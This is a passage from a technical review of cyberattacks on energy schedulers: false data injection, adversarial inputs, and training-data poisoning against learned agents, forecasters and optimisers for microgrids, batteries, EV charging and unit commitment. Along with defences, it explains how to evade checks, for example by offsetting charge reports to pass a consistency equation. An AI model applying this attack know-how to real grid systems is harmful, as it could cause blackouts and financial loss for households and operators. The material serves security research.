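A wrong command from an hourly scheduler can leave too little stored energy for the evening, as in the earlier example of the 0.2 MWh shortfall, but it does not make the voltage oscillate within seconds. No published experiment appears to report the unserved energy caused by an attack on a learned scheduler at an islanded site.

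If the Rockhampton microgrid lost its grid connection on a still night, its battery would have to supply the 289 kW of average load that the diesel generator cannot, ignoring the site's hydrogen storage. If an attack overstated the battery's state of charge by five percentage points, or 265 kWh, and the agent planned to use all of the reported charge, the site would run short about 55 minutes earlier than expected. At a grid-connected site, buying the missing 265 kWh would cost about AUD 83 at the average purchase price.

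Links between neighbouring microgrids could provide some of the support that an islanded site lacks. *A Coordinated Day-Ahead and Real-Time Networked Multi-Microgrid Scheduling Framework* (2026) trains a scheduler for each microgrid against disturbed readings, while a separate optimisation method sets how much energy the microgrids exchange. A neighbour with spare energy could then cover one site's mistake, but all the sites could run short at the same time if they relied on the same false forecast.

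### Why a lower reward does not identify the harm

Researchers often report how far an attack reduces the agent's reward. For a scheduler, that single number usually combines several kinds of damage:

loss of reward = extra cost + w₁ · extra violations + w₂ · extra unserved energy

Here w₁ and w₂ are the designers' penalty weights. If an attack lowers the Rockhampton agent's total reward by AUD 1,000, the same drop could mean that the site bought about 3,200 kWh it did not need or that it failed to supply 200 kWh, which is penalised at AUD 5 per kilowatt-hour. A 200 kWh shortfall is enough to black out all 1,000 households for about 26 minutes at average load.

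The weights also affect which attack looks worse. With a penalty of AUD 20 per kilowatt-hour, the same blackout would lower the reward by AUD 4,000, while the needless purchase would still lower it by AUD 1,000.

Li and colleagues define the reward as the operator's profit minus two penalties, one for changing the equipment's output too quickly and one for an imbalance between heat supply and demand. They state that their profit figures include potential penalties and losses from attacks, so even the loss of 599 yuan may partly be a penalty for failing to balance heat supply and demand. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains a microgrid scheduler on a reward that combines a resilience index with a term for battery life, so a lower score could mean a less secure supply or a more worn battery.

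A reward can also omit a physical limit. Domínguez and colleagues' running-cost formula includes energy purchases, reactive power, battery wear and line losses, but not voltage. Under a more deliberate attack than the random errors, the rewards of two protected agents differed by a factor of three, but the lowest voltage was 0.979 per unit with both.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* shows that ranking attacks by lost reward can lead defenders to prepare for the one that is less dangerous to the network. The fast gradient sign method reduced reward more than projected gradient descent did, but projected gradient descent caused more voltage violations with changes to the readings less than half as large.

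Simulators calculate each term before adding them up, so researchers could easily report the terms separately. *A Cyber-Physical Simulation Framework for Resilient Microgrids* (Das and Mitra, 2026) does this for a connected 33-bus microgrid with a 3 MWh battery. The controller follows fixed rules, charging the battery when solar output exceeds the load and discharging it when solar output falls short, within set charge limits. The attacks falsify the load at up to four buses.

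Two of their scenarios differ only in how often attacks occur. Doubling the probability of an attack raised the three-day energy cost by 6.9%, from 105,687 to 112,941 rupees. It also doubled the share of time steps with a voltage violation, from 4.3% (about three hours) to 8.7% (about six hours). If the simulator also used the false loads to calculate the voltages, some of those violations would not occur on a real network.

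## False reports from participants and corrupted training data

Most of the attackers in the experiments above are outsiders who gain nothing from the damage. Households and vehicle owners who take part in an energy scheme have easier access because they submit their own data to it, and they may be able to profit from falsifying that data.

### Understating a battery's charge

Elshazly, Elgarhy and colleagues (2024), in *False Data Injection Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Based Charging Coordination in Smart Grids*, simulated ten homes with batteries on one feeder, using consumption and solar data from real households in New South Wales. Every hour, each home reports its state of charge, and a learned agent divides the available charging power among the homes. The agent reads the ten reports and a cap, C_max, which is the most charging power the grid can spare. It gives each home a share,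 and the shares add up to at most one. The reward has three parts:

reward = energy saving + fairness + satisfaction

The energy saving is (C_max − power used) / C_max, but a large penalty replaces it if the total exceeds the cap. Fairness is 1 − (standard deviation / mean) of the charge levels, so it is highest when all the batteries are equally full. Satisfaction rises with each home's charge up to an upper threshold.

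The fairness term gives customers a reason to understate their battery charge. Suppose two homes both have batteries at 40%, and one starts reporting half its true charge. An agent rewarded only for equalising the reported charges would favour that home until its battery held 53% and the honest home's held 27%, when both would report 27%.

Elshazly and colleagues tested five kinds of false report, with two or four of the ten homes cheating. The cap equalled the homes' average consumption in the scarce case and was two-thirds higher in the ample case.

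| What the cheats reported | Average charge when power was scarce (honest / cheats) | Average charge when power was ample (honest / cheats) | Extra charging power when power was scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 28% / 28% | 57% / 57% | – |
| A fixed fraction of the true charge, between 0.1 and 0.7 | 26% / 32% | 55% / 60% | 7.6% |
| A fraction in the same range that changed every hour | 23% / 35% | 53% / 62% | 9.0% |
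| Zero during chosen hours | 21% / 38% | 51% / 65% | 11.0% |
| A reduction that grew over the day to a tenth of the true charge | 19% / 41% | 49% / 67% | 13.5% |
| 10% to 30% less than the true charge, in high-demand hours only | 18% / 42% | 47% / 69% | 15.5% |

In the worst case, honest homes lost more than a third of their stored energy. If these figures come from the runs with four dishonest homes, the average charge across all ten homes stayed at about 28% when power was scarce, so the attack mostly moved energy from the honest homes to those four. The extra charging power should have raised that average, so it is unclear where it went.

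The order of the results is also odd, because the smallest lies brought the largest gains. Under the gradual attack, the cheating homes' batteries averaged 41% charge. These homes never understated their charge by more than a tenth, so they reported around 37% or more, while the honest homes reported 19%. An agent that gives priority to low charge should have favoured the honest homes. The finding that understating charge brings more power is plausible, but the ranking of the five methods is not reliable.

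The experiment models only one network limit, a cap on total charging power, and its reported results include no violations of that cap. False charge reports change how the agent divides the power, but not the cap itself. An attacker who falsified the cap could do more physical damage. Elshazly and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of 12 vehicle chargers in which attacks on a customer's app, or on the link between the network operator and the charging coordinator, could push the grid past its operating limits.

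Households that cheat gain little money. In a hypothetical 10 kWh battery, the increase from 28% to 42% is 1.4 kWh, and the household would normally still pay for that energy. It gains priority in charging, which is worth most before an evening of high prices or a power cut. Cheating can work against systems that don't use machine learning, too. Elshazly and colleagues note that vehicles sending false reports to a conventional optimiser also charged at the expense of those that reported truthfully.

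### Catching a false charge report

The simulation updates each battery with an equation that a coordinator could also use to check the reports:

next charge = present charge + (energy delivered − net energy used) / capacity

Suppose a home with a 10 kWh battery always reports a tenth of its true charge, so at 50% it reports 5%. The coordinator delivers 3 kWh and the home uses 1 kWh. The true charge rises to 70%, and the home reports 7%. But applying the equation to the reported 5% gives 25%, and this mismatch shows that the reports are false.

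A more careful dishonest participant would subtract a fixed 20 percentage points from its battery's true charge level. The reported level would then rise from 30% to 50%, exactly as the equation predicts. The false reports would become detectable only when the battery filled up and stopped accepting energy at a reported 80%.

The check also needs a meter that the customer can't alter, and Elshazly and colleagues assume that customers may tamper with theirs. A meter at the head of the feeder would show that the homes' readings did not match the total, but not which home's readings were false.

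The paper's own defence is a neural network that checks a day of reports from one home. It classified 98.3% of days correctly and raised false alarms on 2.3% of honest days. A flagged home gets no charging power until somebody inspects its meter. Among 1,000 honest homes, the detector would wrongly cut off about 23 a day, so the defence could deprive more people of charge than the cheats do.

The real false alarm rate could be higher. Four-fifths of the honest days in the data were synthetic, and Elshazly and colleagues made them by interpolating between real days before splitting the data into training and test sets. Some test days were therefore probably very similar to training days. The researchers also tested the detector only on the five kinds of false report it was trained on.

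### False bids in a vehicle auction

A participant can also mislead other participants' agents through a market. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Offense and defence against adversarial sample*, simulated an auction in which electric vehicles with spare energy sell to vehicles that need it. A microgrid control centre runs the auction ten times per round, with 5 to 20 buyers and as many sellers. Each buyer's agent reads its own demand, total demand, total supply, and whether it took part in the previous auction, then chooses one of ten prices and one of ten quantities.

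The attacker is a participant who misstates its own demand or supply. This changes the totals the other agents read, so they may bid badly. The attacker chooses the false amount using the fast gradient sign method, restricted to the inputs it can influence. For a buyer, those are its own demand and total demand. The attacker also needs the network's weights, which are easier to get here than in most white-box attacks, because a dishonest buyer already has a copy if all buyers use the same trained network.

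Li, Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the buyers' average cost rises or the sellers' average profit falls over a round. Attacks on buyers succeeded in 32% to 52% of cases, and larger false amounts did not raise the success rate. This is weak evidence that the attacks work, because a random change to the results would also raise the average cost about half the time. The evidence for attacks on sellers is stronger. With 20 sellers, the success rate rose from 45% at the smallest false amount to 69% at the largest.

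The average loss was greater when there were few participants, which makes sense because each bidder then accounts for more of the total. Sellers also had a limited amount to lose, since their agents earned only 36% to 44% more than random bidding. An attack that made them bid no better than chance would cost them about 30% of their profit.

The cost figures do not show who gained. Li, Yang and colleagues calculate a buyer's cost as its bid price times its quantity, and double it if the bid fails because the buyer may then have to buy elsewhere at a higher price. A rise in this cost could mean that buyers paid sellers more, which is a transfer. It could also mean that trades fell through, leaving one vehicle short of energy and another with energy it could not sell. The study measures the average for the attacker's own group and does not show that the attacker itself gained.

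The vehicles' charging points would record the energy delivered. A buyer who won 3 kWh and took only 2 kWh would be easy to identify, and the scheme could charge the buyer for the difference. But a false bid that loses the auction leads to no delivery, so there is no meter reading to check it against, although the bid may already have misled every other agent. The auctioneer would have to look for suspicious patterns in the bids. Li, Yang and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it generally caught more than 80% of the false data aimed at buyers but only somewhat more than 60% of that aimed at sellers.

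### Poisoning an agent that sets prices

The attacks above mislead agents that have finished learning. *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) is an early demonstration of poisoning in this field. Its agent sets energy prices for microgrids whose customers are prosumers, who both use and produce energy, and learns from the results. The attacker controls a small fraction of the microgrid controllers and falsifies the data they send back.

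Such an agent learns from trajectories, which are records of what it observed, what prices it set and what reward followed. It calculates an adjustment gᵢ to its network from each trajectory and then applies the average:

g = (1/N) · Σ gᵢ

The attack alters some trajectories so that this average points in the opposite direction. The agent then makes the prices worse while calculating that they are improving.

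A simple example shows why an attacker may need only a few controllers. Suppose 20 controllers each send one trajectory, and each honest trajectory leads to an adjustment of +1. If the attacker controls one of them and makes its adjustment −9, the average falls to (19 − 9) / 20 = +0.5, and the agent learns half as fast. If the attacker makes it −39, the average is −1, and the agent unlearns as fast as it would otherwise have learned.

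Gunn and colleagues found the same two stages. Falsified data from a small fraction of controllers significantly slowed the agent's learning, and larger changes made it operate at a loss. Customers also paid more for energy, used their batteries less and had higher peak demand. They may have used their batteries less because the badly set prices left too little difference between cheap and expensive hours. Higher peaks bring a network closer to its limits but do not necessarily violate them.

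The defence removes the trajectories with the most influence on the average. In the example, it would discard the −39 because the other nineteen values are all +1. An attacker could avoid this by sending −1, which is no larger in magnitude than an honest value, but the average would then fall only to 0.9. The fewer controllers an attacker has, the more extreme each one's data must be. But a defender who discards extreme data will also lose honest records of rare events such as heat waves, which the agent may most need to learn from.

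Later work on reinforcement learning in general found that attackers may need even less. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes attacks that made agents learn poor policies by altering only the rewards, and only in a small fraction of training steps, without knowing the learning algorithm.

Participants could also profit from poisoning the training data. *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems* (Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri, 2023) studies companies that learn customers' habits to decide what incentive to offer them for using less power. The data travel over open communication channels, which exposes them to tampering. Customers who made themselves look harder to persuade might receive a better offer.

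### Access, losses and settlement

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Who loses | Kind of loss | What settlement meters could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False charge reports, Elshazly and colleagues | One home's report | Honest homes | Mostly a transfer of stored energy | Changes in reported charge that don't match the energy delivered and used |
| False bids, Li, Yang and colleagues | One bid, and a copy of the bidding network | Other buyers or sellers | A transfer if prices move, a loss to both sides if trades fail | Energy won but not taken or supplied; nothing for losing bids |
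| Poisoned pricing, Gunn and colleagues | Data from a small fraction of controllers while the agent is learning | The price-setter and its customers | A loss to both | Reported consumption that differs from billed consumption |

Understating a battery's charge requires the least access and has the clearest benefit for the attacker. Poisoning the training data requires the most access and benefits neither the price-setter nor its customers, though an outside supplier might gain if the microgrids bought more power at peak times.

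Settlement is the later calculation of who owes what, based on metered energy. It can correct a bill, but it comes too late to help a home whose battery was nearly empty during a power cut. It is more useful against poisoning, because training can be delayed until the readings are settled. If a price-setter learned only from settled meter readings, a dishonest customer would have to consume energy in an unusual way, and pay for it, to mislead the price-setter. However, the price-setter would also respond more slowly to real changes in demand.

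### How the profit motive shapes the harm

A participant who cheats for profit needs the scheme to keep running. If the feeder trips, every battery on it stops charging, including the cheater's, and an engineer investigates.

Self-interested attacks therefore aim to leave the system working. *Exploration of For-Purpose Decentralized Algorithmic Cyber Attacks in EV Charging Control* (2023) describes vehicles that agree on a charging schedule by exchanging data over many rounds of a conventional optimisation. In every round, a dishonest vehicle adds 2ωC to the data it sends, where C is its own charging schedule and ω sets the strength of the attack. This term is the gradient of ω‖C‖², so the optimisation behaves as if the group had agreed to penalise high charging power for that vehicle. The vehicle gets a smoother schedule that is gentler on its battery, and the calculation still converges.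 In a three-vehicle example in *Targeted Algorithmic Purpose-Driven Cyber Attacks in Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (2025), an attacker flattens its charging in this way.

*Catching Cheats* (2018) covers companies that each manage a fleet of vehicles. In one of its attacks, a dishonest company chooses the schedule that is best for itself and refuses to change it, so that its competitors have to plan around it.

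By contrast, an attack meant only to hurt others can lose the attacker a lot of money. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) tested an attacker in a simulated stock market. Like the dishonest bidder in the vehicle auction, it could place only its own orders. It cut the victims' returns by 64% to 95%, but lost 14% to 43% of its starting budget. Because the first range is a share of returns and the second is a share of the whole budget, the attacker can lose more money than the victim. For example, if both began with €100,000 and the victim would have earned €5,000, an 83% cut in returns would cost the victim €4,150, while a 16% loss would cost the attacker €16,000. Such an attack makes sense only for someone with another reason to want the victim to fail, such as a competitor.

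An attacker can choose false data to damage the grid. In *PHANTOM Physics Aware Adversarial Attacks on EVCS* (2026), learned attacks on vehicle charging stations disrupted load balancing and caused voltage instability that spread between the local and transmission grids.

False data can still bring both profit and physical harm when energy is scarce. On an islanded microgrid that lets prices rise during a shortage, the owner of a full battery earns more if false data leave the neighbours' batteries empty. That owner would want a shortage severe enough to raise the price but not to shut down the whole microgrid. None of the three experiments with learned agents includes such a seller.

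## The same false data given to forecasters and optimisers

A false price or load forecast can mislead any scheduler that relies on it, so some of the harm from attacks on learned agents may come from the bad data rather than the agent. Giving similar data to conventional optimisers helps show how much. Most of the optimisers that researchers have attacked still depend on a neural network, but only to forecast prices or demand, and an exact method then makes the schedule.

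### A flexible factory and a false price forecast

Kortmann and Cramer trained a network with 374,000 parameters on German electricity prices from 2023 and 2024, keeping November 2024 for testing. Its inputs are the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, solar output, and onshore and offshore wind, and it predicts all 24 hourly prices for the next day.

A linear program uses these prices to schedule a factory that draws 1 MW on average. The factory can run at anything from half power to a maximum that the researchers varied from 5% to 50% above the average. It can store three hours' worth of product and must make the same total amount every day. Without an attack, this scheduling cut the electricity bill by 3.2% with 5% spare capacity and by 8.3% with 50%, compared with running at constant power.

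The attacker alters the network's inputs. Besides an untargeted attack, the researchers tried a targeted one that pulls the forecast towards a mirror image:

target price = daily mean − 3 × (forecast price − daily mean)

If the mean price is €90 per MWh, an hour with a forecast price of €60 gets a target of €180, and an hour with a forecast price of €120 gets a target of zero. With a small perturbation budget, the attack moves the forecast only part of the way to its target.

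The budget ε here is measured in standard deviations of each input, not as a share of its range. For an input spread evenly over its range, ε = 0.1 is about 3% of that range. The researchers compared the altered inputs with the originals by eye and judged 0.1 to be the most a person might overlook. Both attacks changed the solar and onshore wind forecasts most.

The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the mirror attack but cost the factory less, and it hardly changed the bill up to ε = 0.1. The mirror attack raised costs moderately, and the factory kept about 90% of its savings from flexible operation. For the most flexible factory, losing a tenth of the savings would add about 0.9% to the bill.

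At ε = 0.5, the mirror attack wiped out the most flexible factories' savings, while every factory kept more than 70% of its savings under the untargeted attack. But changes of that size left visible jumps in the wind forecasts.

### Why the larger forecast error cost less

The untargeted attack often raised or lowered the whole day's prices together. Such a shift leaves the best schedule unchanged because the factory buys the same amount of energy every day. The mirror attack instead changed which hours looked cheap.

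Kortmann and Cramer compared the optimal basis with and without the attack to see how often the attacks moved the best schedule to a different corner of the feasible region. The basis is the set of variables that the solver calculates from the constraints after fixing every other variable at one of its limits. A different basis usually means a different corner. In this problem, it means the factory reaches full power, minimum power, or its storage limits in different hours.

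The share of the basis that changed rose with the attack budget and was larger for the mirror attack. At ε = 0.5, about 45% of the basis changed for the factory with 50% spare capacity, compared with about 5% for the factory with 5% spare capacity.

The factory's limits suggest why. With 5% of spare capacity, it can run at no more than 1.05 MW. If it runs at full power except for k hours at half power, its daily total is

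1.05 × (24 − k) + 0.5 × k = 24 MWh, so k ≈ 2.2

The factory therefore saves money mainly by cutting production in the two most expensive hours, and a false forecast matters only if it changes which two hours appear most expensive. With 50% spare capacity, the same calculation gives k = 12, although the small store prevents the factory from cutting production for all twelve hours in a row. Its schedule then depends on how prices compare throughout the day, so the attacker has many more decisions to change.

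A more flexible factory also has larger savings to lose. Up to about ε = 0.25, factories at every level of flexibility lost almost the same share of their savings. Above ε = 0.35, the order of the bills reversed, and the most flexible factories paid the most.

The savings left after an attack also depended on the season. The researchers retrained the network for each month of 2024 and repeated the test on the factory with 50% spare capacity. In winter, the mirror attack at ε = 0.5 left savings of about zero. In summer, some savings remained at the same ε, because solar power gives summer prices a strong midday dip that was hard to invert.

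### Four electrolysis plants

Kortmann and Cramer then gave the model the limits of four industrial electrolysis processes, which produce copper, chlorine, aluminium and hydrogen. The losses below are for the mirror attack in November 2024, and the figures in brackets are the share of the savings lost.

| Process and average power | Bill at constant power | Savings from flexible running | Loss at ε = 0.1 | Loss at ε = 0.5 |
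|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 15 MW | €1,233,000 | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine, 2.3 MW | €193,000 | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium, 90 MW | €7,412,000 | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen, 100 MW | €8,235,000 | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

Only the aluminium plant would have done better by ignoring prices. At the largest budget, it paid about €96,500 more than it would have at constant power. The hydrogen plant lost the most money at both budgets, but at ε = 0.1 its loss was under 0.6% of its monthly bill.

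The hydrogen plant can also shut down completely, so its optimiser has to make on/off decisions that a linear program cannot represent. The mirror attack changed more than 10% of these decisions at the largest budget, compared with about 7% for the untargeted attack. The researchers found no sign that the on/off decisions made this plant more vulnerable than the others.

These small losses don't set an upper limit on what a well-hidden attack could cost. The attacker knew the forecasting network's weights, which helped, but the mirror target is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for a particular plant's limits. Kortmann and Cramer expect that an attack designed around the scheduling problem could cost more. The budget of 0.1 is based on a visual check, and a statistical test might detect smaller changes.

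### A battery that lives on price differences

A factory that schedules badly still makes its product, but a battery that trades electricity earns only from price differences, so a bad forecast can turn its profit into a loss. Cramer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage*, simulated this for a 1,200 kWh battery. The operator predicts the next day's prices from forecasts of residual load (demand minus wind and solar output), and a linear program then chooses when to buy and sell.

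The attacker sees only the load forecasts that go in and the trades that come out, not the forecasting model or the optimiser. Cramer used such records to train a substitute model that imitates both forecasting and optimisation. The attack applies the fast gradient sign method to this substitute to push the trades towards a constant, because a battery should earn less when its trades don't respond to prices.

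Cramer tested three forecasting models over every day of 2019. With either of the two neural networks, the battery's profit fell quickly as the attack grew and then became a loss. A battery that traded a constant amount would earn roughly nothing, so the attack must have pushed the trades past the attack's target. On 1 July, for example, the attacked battery charged between six and seven in the morning, when the price peaked.

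The third model was LASSO, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small. Its profit fell much more slowly because its forecasts consist mostly of a constant that the attack cannot change. This also made its forecasts less accurate, and without an attack it earned significantly less than the neural networks.

All three models fed the same optimiser, so the difference in losses came from the forecasters. An exact optimiser gives little protection if small input changes can distort the price forecasts it receives from a network.

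Cramer's earlier conference paper, *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, compared a grid-scale battery with a chlorine plant. Stronger attacks changed both schedules more, but considerable financial losses occurred particularly with the battery.

### Schedules that look too cheap

Unlike false prices, false data about demand or equipment can lead an optimiser to a schedule that the equipment cannot carry out. In *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets*, Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo (2025) studied microgrids that make undetectable changes to the data of other microgrids and the system operator. They combined linear optimisation theory with statistical learning to find false inputs that produce solutions resembling normal ones.

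False data can produce two kinds of bad schedule. A suboptimal, feasible schedule meets the real constraints but costs more than necessary. A super-optimal, infeasible schedule appears to cost less than the true optimum only because it breaks a real constraint.

Suppose a microgrid needs 500 kW for an hour and the cheapest supply costs €100 per MWh, or €50 in total. If false data lower the apparent need by 12%, to 440 kW, the optimiser finds a schedule that costs €44. When the hour arrives, 60 kW of demand has no planned supply. An operator who watches for unusually high costs would see nothing wrong in advance.

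Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo found that microgrids could artificially lower their consumption by up to 12% without triggering alarms. They could increase this amount by a further 14% to 22%, depending on how the operator monitored the system. The participants in this market are optimisers, so the attack can produce an infeasible plan without a learned agent. More solar generation could reduce the attacks' effect but also introduced new risks.

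### False temperatures and generators left off

Two studies from 2019 traced how false forecasts lead to power shortages. Because many large generators take hours to start, grid operators decide a day ahead which ones to switch on, a task called unit commitment. On the day, economic dispatch sets the output of the generators that are running. If these generators cannot meet the true demand, the operator must shed load, or deliberately disconnect customers.

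Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with Swiss demand data. They trained three neural networks to forecast demand from past demand, the calendar and temperature forecasts for major cities. The attacker could alter only the temperatures, which came from an outside weather service, and either queried the forecaster or trained a substitute for it on historical data.

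Changing the temperatures by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) raised the average forecast error from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%. Even a 1 °F change moved the forecast by over 500 MW in some hours, for a country whose demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Real demand would not plausibly change that much in response to such a small temperature difference. The networks had probably learned an exaggerated response to unusual temperature patterns, and the attack exploited it.

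The researchers then ran conventional unit commitment and dispatch on a simplified Swiss system with seven generators and no network limits. Forecasts that were too high made the operator start generators it didn't need. An hour's operation usually cost $72,000, and on some days the extra cost was four to five times that, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's cost.

Forecasts that were too low did more serious damage. In a ten-week test with changes of up to 4 °F, the system shed load on 27% of days under the substitute attack and 31% under the query attack. The reserve was 3% of the forecast, or about 240 MW on a forecast of 8,000 MW, but the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. In one case, the false forecast left a 1,500 MW generator switched off at the peak.

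The generators also failed to follow rapid rises in demand on 86% to 90% of days. This figure is harder to interpret, because Chen, Tan and Zhang give no matching figure for days without an attack.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, extended the test to networks with line limits. Their 14-bus grid had generating capacity of more than 1.5 times the yearly peak load, and it shed no load when the forecasts were correct. Any shortage therefore came from generators being off or in the wrong place.

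An attacker who knew the power network looked for lines and generators close to their limits and picked a load near them. The attacker then tried raising and lowering that load's forecast, kept whichever change was more likely to alter the generator schedule, and moved on to the next load if the schedule stayed the same.

With temperature changes of up to 5 °F (2.8 °C), this attack caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for one load was enough to cause shedding on more than 40 days. An attacker who did not know the network and chose loads at random caused shedding less often, but the grid was still very vulnerable. In a one-day test on a 118-bus grid, false forecasts for five or ten loads overloaded lines and caused load shedding.

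These frequencies probably overstate the danger to a real grid. The simulated operator made one plan and kept it, but a real operator would see demand rising above the forecast during the day and could start fast generators or import power. A count of days also doesn't measure how many customers lost supply or for how long. Still, the simulations show that false data can cause physical harm without a learned agent, because the dispatch software respected every limit it was given but scheduled generation for the wrong demand.

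An operator could reduce the risk with a larger reserve or a second source of weather data. Replacing the dispatch software would not help, because any scheduler that used the same forecast could leave the same generators off.

### A false bargain sent to many customers

The attacks on load forecasts still depended on a neural network's errors. Tang, Guerrero and Zio (2024), in *Securing demand–response in smart grids against false pricing attacks*, simulated customers who follow a fixed formula, so no learned model stands between the false data and the grid. The customers are on a standard 34-node test feeder and adjust their electricity use to the price. Each chooses the consumption d that maximises

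ωd − (β/2)d² − λd

The first two terms measure how much the customer values the electricity, and λ is its price. Setting the slope to zero gives

d = (ω − λ) / β

If an attacker halves the price that the customer's meter receives, consumption rises by λ/(2β), unless the customer reaches a minimum or maximum first. Not every customer reacts at once, and the probability of responding grows with the difference between the real-time price and the price announced the day before.

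The attacker therefore attacks at 17:00, when the real-time price is already well below the announced one. The extra consumption can overload lines, and the operator then sheds the minimum load needed to bring them back within limits. The share of demand left unserved was 0.31% with two nodes attacked, 0.90% with eight and 1.96% with sixteen.

In this experiment, only the attacker and, in some runs, the defender are learning programs. The attacker learned by trial and error which group of neighbouring nodes to attack. It mostly picked the middle and far end of the feeder, and nearly every group included one of the largest consumers. When the defender protected a single node, unserved demand fell from 0.38% to about 0.17% with four nodes attacked, and from 1.96% to 1.2% with sixteen.

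Each customer reasonably buys more because power looks cheap, and the harm comes from many doing so at once. A learned agent or an optimiser that responded to the same price would also add to the load. However, an attacker has to tamper with many meters to have much effect. The pricing rule also makes a long attack harder to sustain, because higher consumption raises the true price in the next hour, and the attacker must falsify the prices again to hide the rise.

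The size of the effect depends on how close the feeder was to its limits beforehand. The model checks only power flows, not voltages, so it would not detect a feeder whose voltage fell too low before any line reached its capacity.

### What a fair comparison needs

None of these results can simply be subtracted from the damage to a learned agent at another site. A battery under Cramer's attack and a household agent in CityLearn differ in their equipment, prices and goals as well as in who makes the schedule. To isolate the agent's share, researchers need to run an agent and an optimiser at the same site, with the same inputs and the same perturbation budget. They can then calculate

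agent's extra harm = (agent's cost under attack − its normal cost) − (optimiser's cost under attack − its normal cost)

Suppose an attack raises an agent's daily cost from €100 to €130, while the same false readings raise the optimiser's cost from €104 to €124. The false data would then add €30 to the agent's cost and €20 to the optimiser's, a difference of €10.

This calculation favours the optimiser if the attacker computed the false readings from the agent's slopes. A second run should therefore attack each controller with the method that raises its cost most, within the same budget. If the optimiser's cost rose to €140 in that run and the agent's was still €130, the optimiser would be more vulnerable. The first run measures how much the same false data raise each controller's cost, and the second shows which controller is safer to use.

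Attack budgets are also comparable only if the attacker has the same access to both controllers. An agent may read only the current price while an optimiser needs 24 price forecasts, so a limit of 5% on each number lets the attacker change far more of the optimiser's input. If the optimiser uses a neural forecaster, altering the weather data and altering the finished price forecast are different attacks. Both controllers should therefore receive false data from the same source and have the same protective clipping. Researchers should report costs and violations of operating limits separately.

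The experiment in *Should we use model-free or model-based control?* (Chehade, Cho and colleagues, 2024) meets several of these conditions, but it had no attacker. The researchers ran a PPO agent and a model predictive controller on the same battery, serving the same residential building at the same prices. The controller used a neural network to forecast price and demand over the next 24 hours. The agent received only the current price, demand, state of charge and hour, and whether it was a weekday.

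The agent's costs were 7.4% above the lowest possible, and the controller's were 13.1% above. With perfect forecasts, the controller's costs matched the minimum exactly, so forecast error explains its entire gap. False forecasts would therefore probably raise the controller's costs. They would not affect this agent, which does not use forecasts, but a false current price or state of charge could affect its decisions.

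Chehade and colleagues also tested both on a commercial building whose demand differed from that in the training data. The agent again came closer to the minimum, at 2.6% above it compared with 4.4% for the other method. But good performance under a natural change in demand does not guarantee good performance under attack.

The 2021 tests by Chen and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison under attack. Learned agents and a model predictive controller ran on the same grids with the same budget, and the attacks hurt the agents far more. However, the controller could not plan for voltages, and the attack suited neural networks better. Cramer's battery study used one site and one optimiser and varied only the forecaster. Adding an agent trained on the same load forecasts would provide the missing comparison for trading losses, but a test of physical harm would also need a network model.

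## False charge readings and damage to the battery

A learned agent and a conventional optimiser both need the battery's charge level as an input, though they may use different forecasts. Software has to estimate the charge level from voltage and current, and the estimate can be far off even without an attacker.

### How software estimates charge

The simplest method, charge counting, starts from a known charge and adds up the current. Gao and Onori (2025), in *Advancing SOC estimation in LiFePO4 batteries*, write it as

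new charge = old charge + current × Δt / (3600 × capacity)

The current is in amperes (positive when charging), the time step Δt is in seconds and the capacity is in ampere-hours. If the current sensor always reads slightly too high, the error in the charge estimate grows with every step. A wrong starting value or an outdated capacity figure also makes the estimate wrong.

Voltage offers a correction, because a battery's resting voltage rises with its charge. A Kalman filter combines the two sources according to how uncertain each one is. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An adaptive estimation approach based on fisher information*, use the form

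estimate = counted charge + K × (charge implied by voltage − counted charge)

K = uncertainty of the count / (uncertainty of the count + uncertainty of the voltage method)

Suppose the count gives 60% and the voltage implies 50%. If both are equally uncertain, K is 0.5 and the estimate is 55%. If the voltage is nearly useless and K is 0.02, the estimate is 59.8%.

The second case is common in lithium iron phosphate batteries, which now dominate large grid projects. Their voltage hardly changes over much of the charge range. Shi and colleagues found that when a charging cell is near 85% charge, a difference of one millivolt can correspond to as much as 20 percentage points of charge. The filter then has to rely on the count, including its drift.

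Shi and colleagues tested a standard Kalman filter and their own improved method on one cell in a laboratory. In each test, they deliberately gave the method a wrong value for the cell's starting charge.

| Condition | Typical error, standard filter (percentage points) | Typical error, improved method (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full charge range, accurate sensors, 25 °C | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Long operation between 20% and 80% | 6.7 | 2.5 |
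| The same, with coarsely rounded voltage readings | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| The same, with a current sensor off by 0.05 A | 15.4 | 3.0 |
| The same, at 10 °C with settings made for 25 °C | 28.1 | 3.3 |

Rounding had little effect because its errors average out, but the faulty current sensor had a much larger one. On this small 1.2 Ah cell, a steady 0.05 A error adds about four percentage points an hour to the charge count, and the standard filter's error reached 26 percentage points. An attacker trying to mislead such a filter would therefore do better with a small, steady error than with large random ones.

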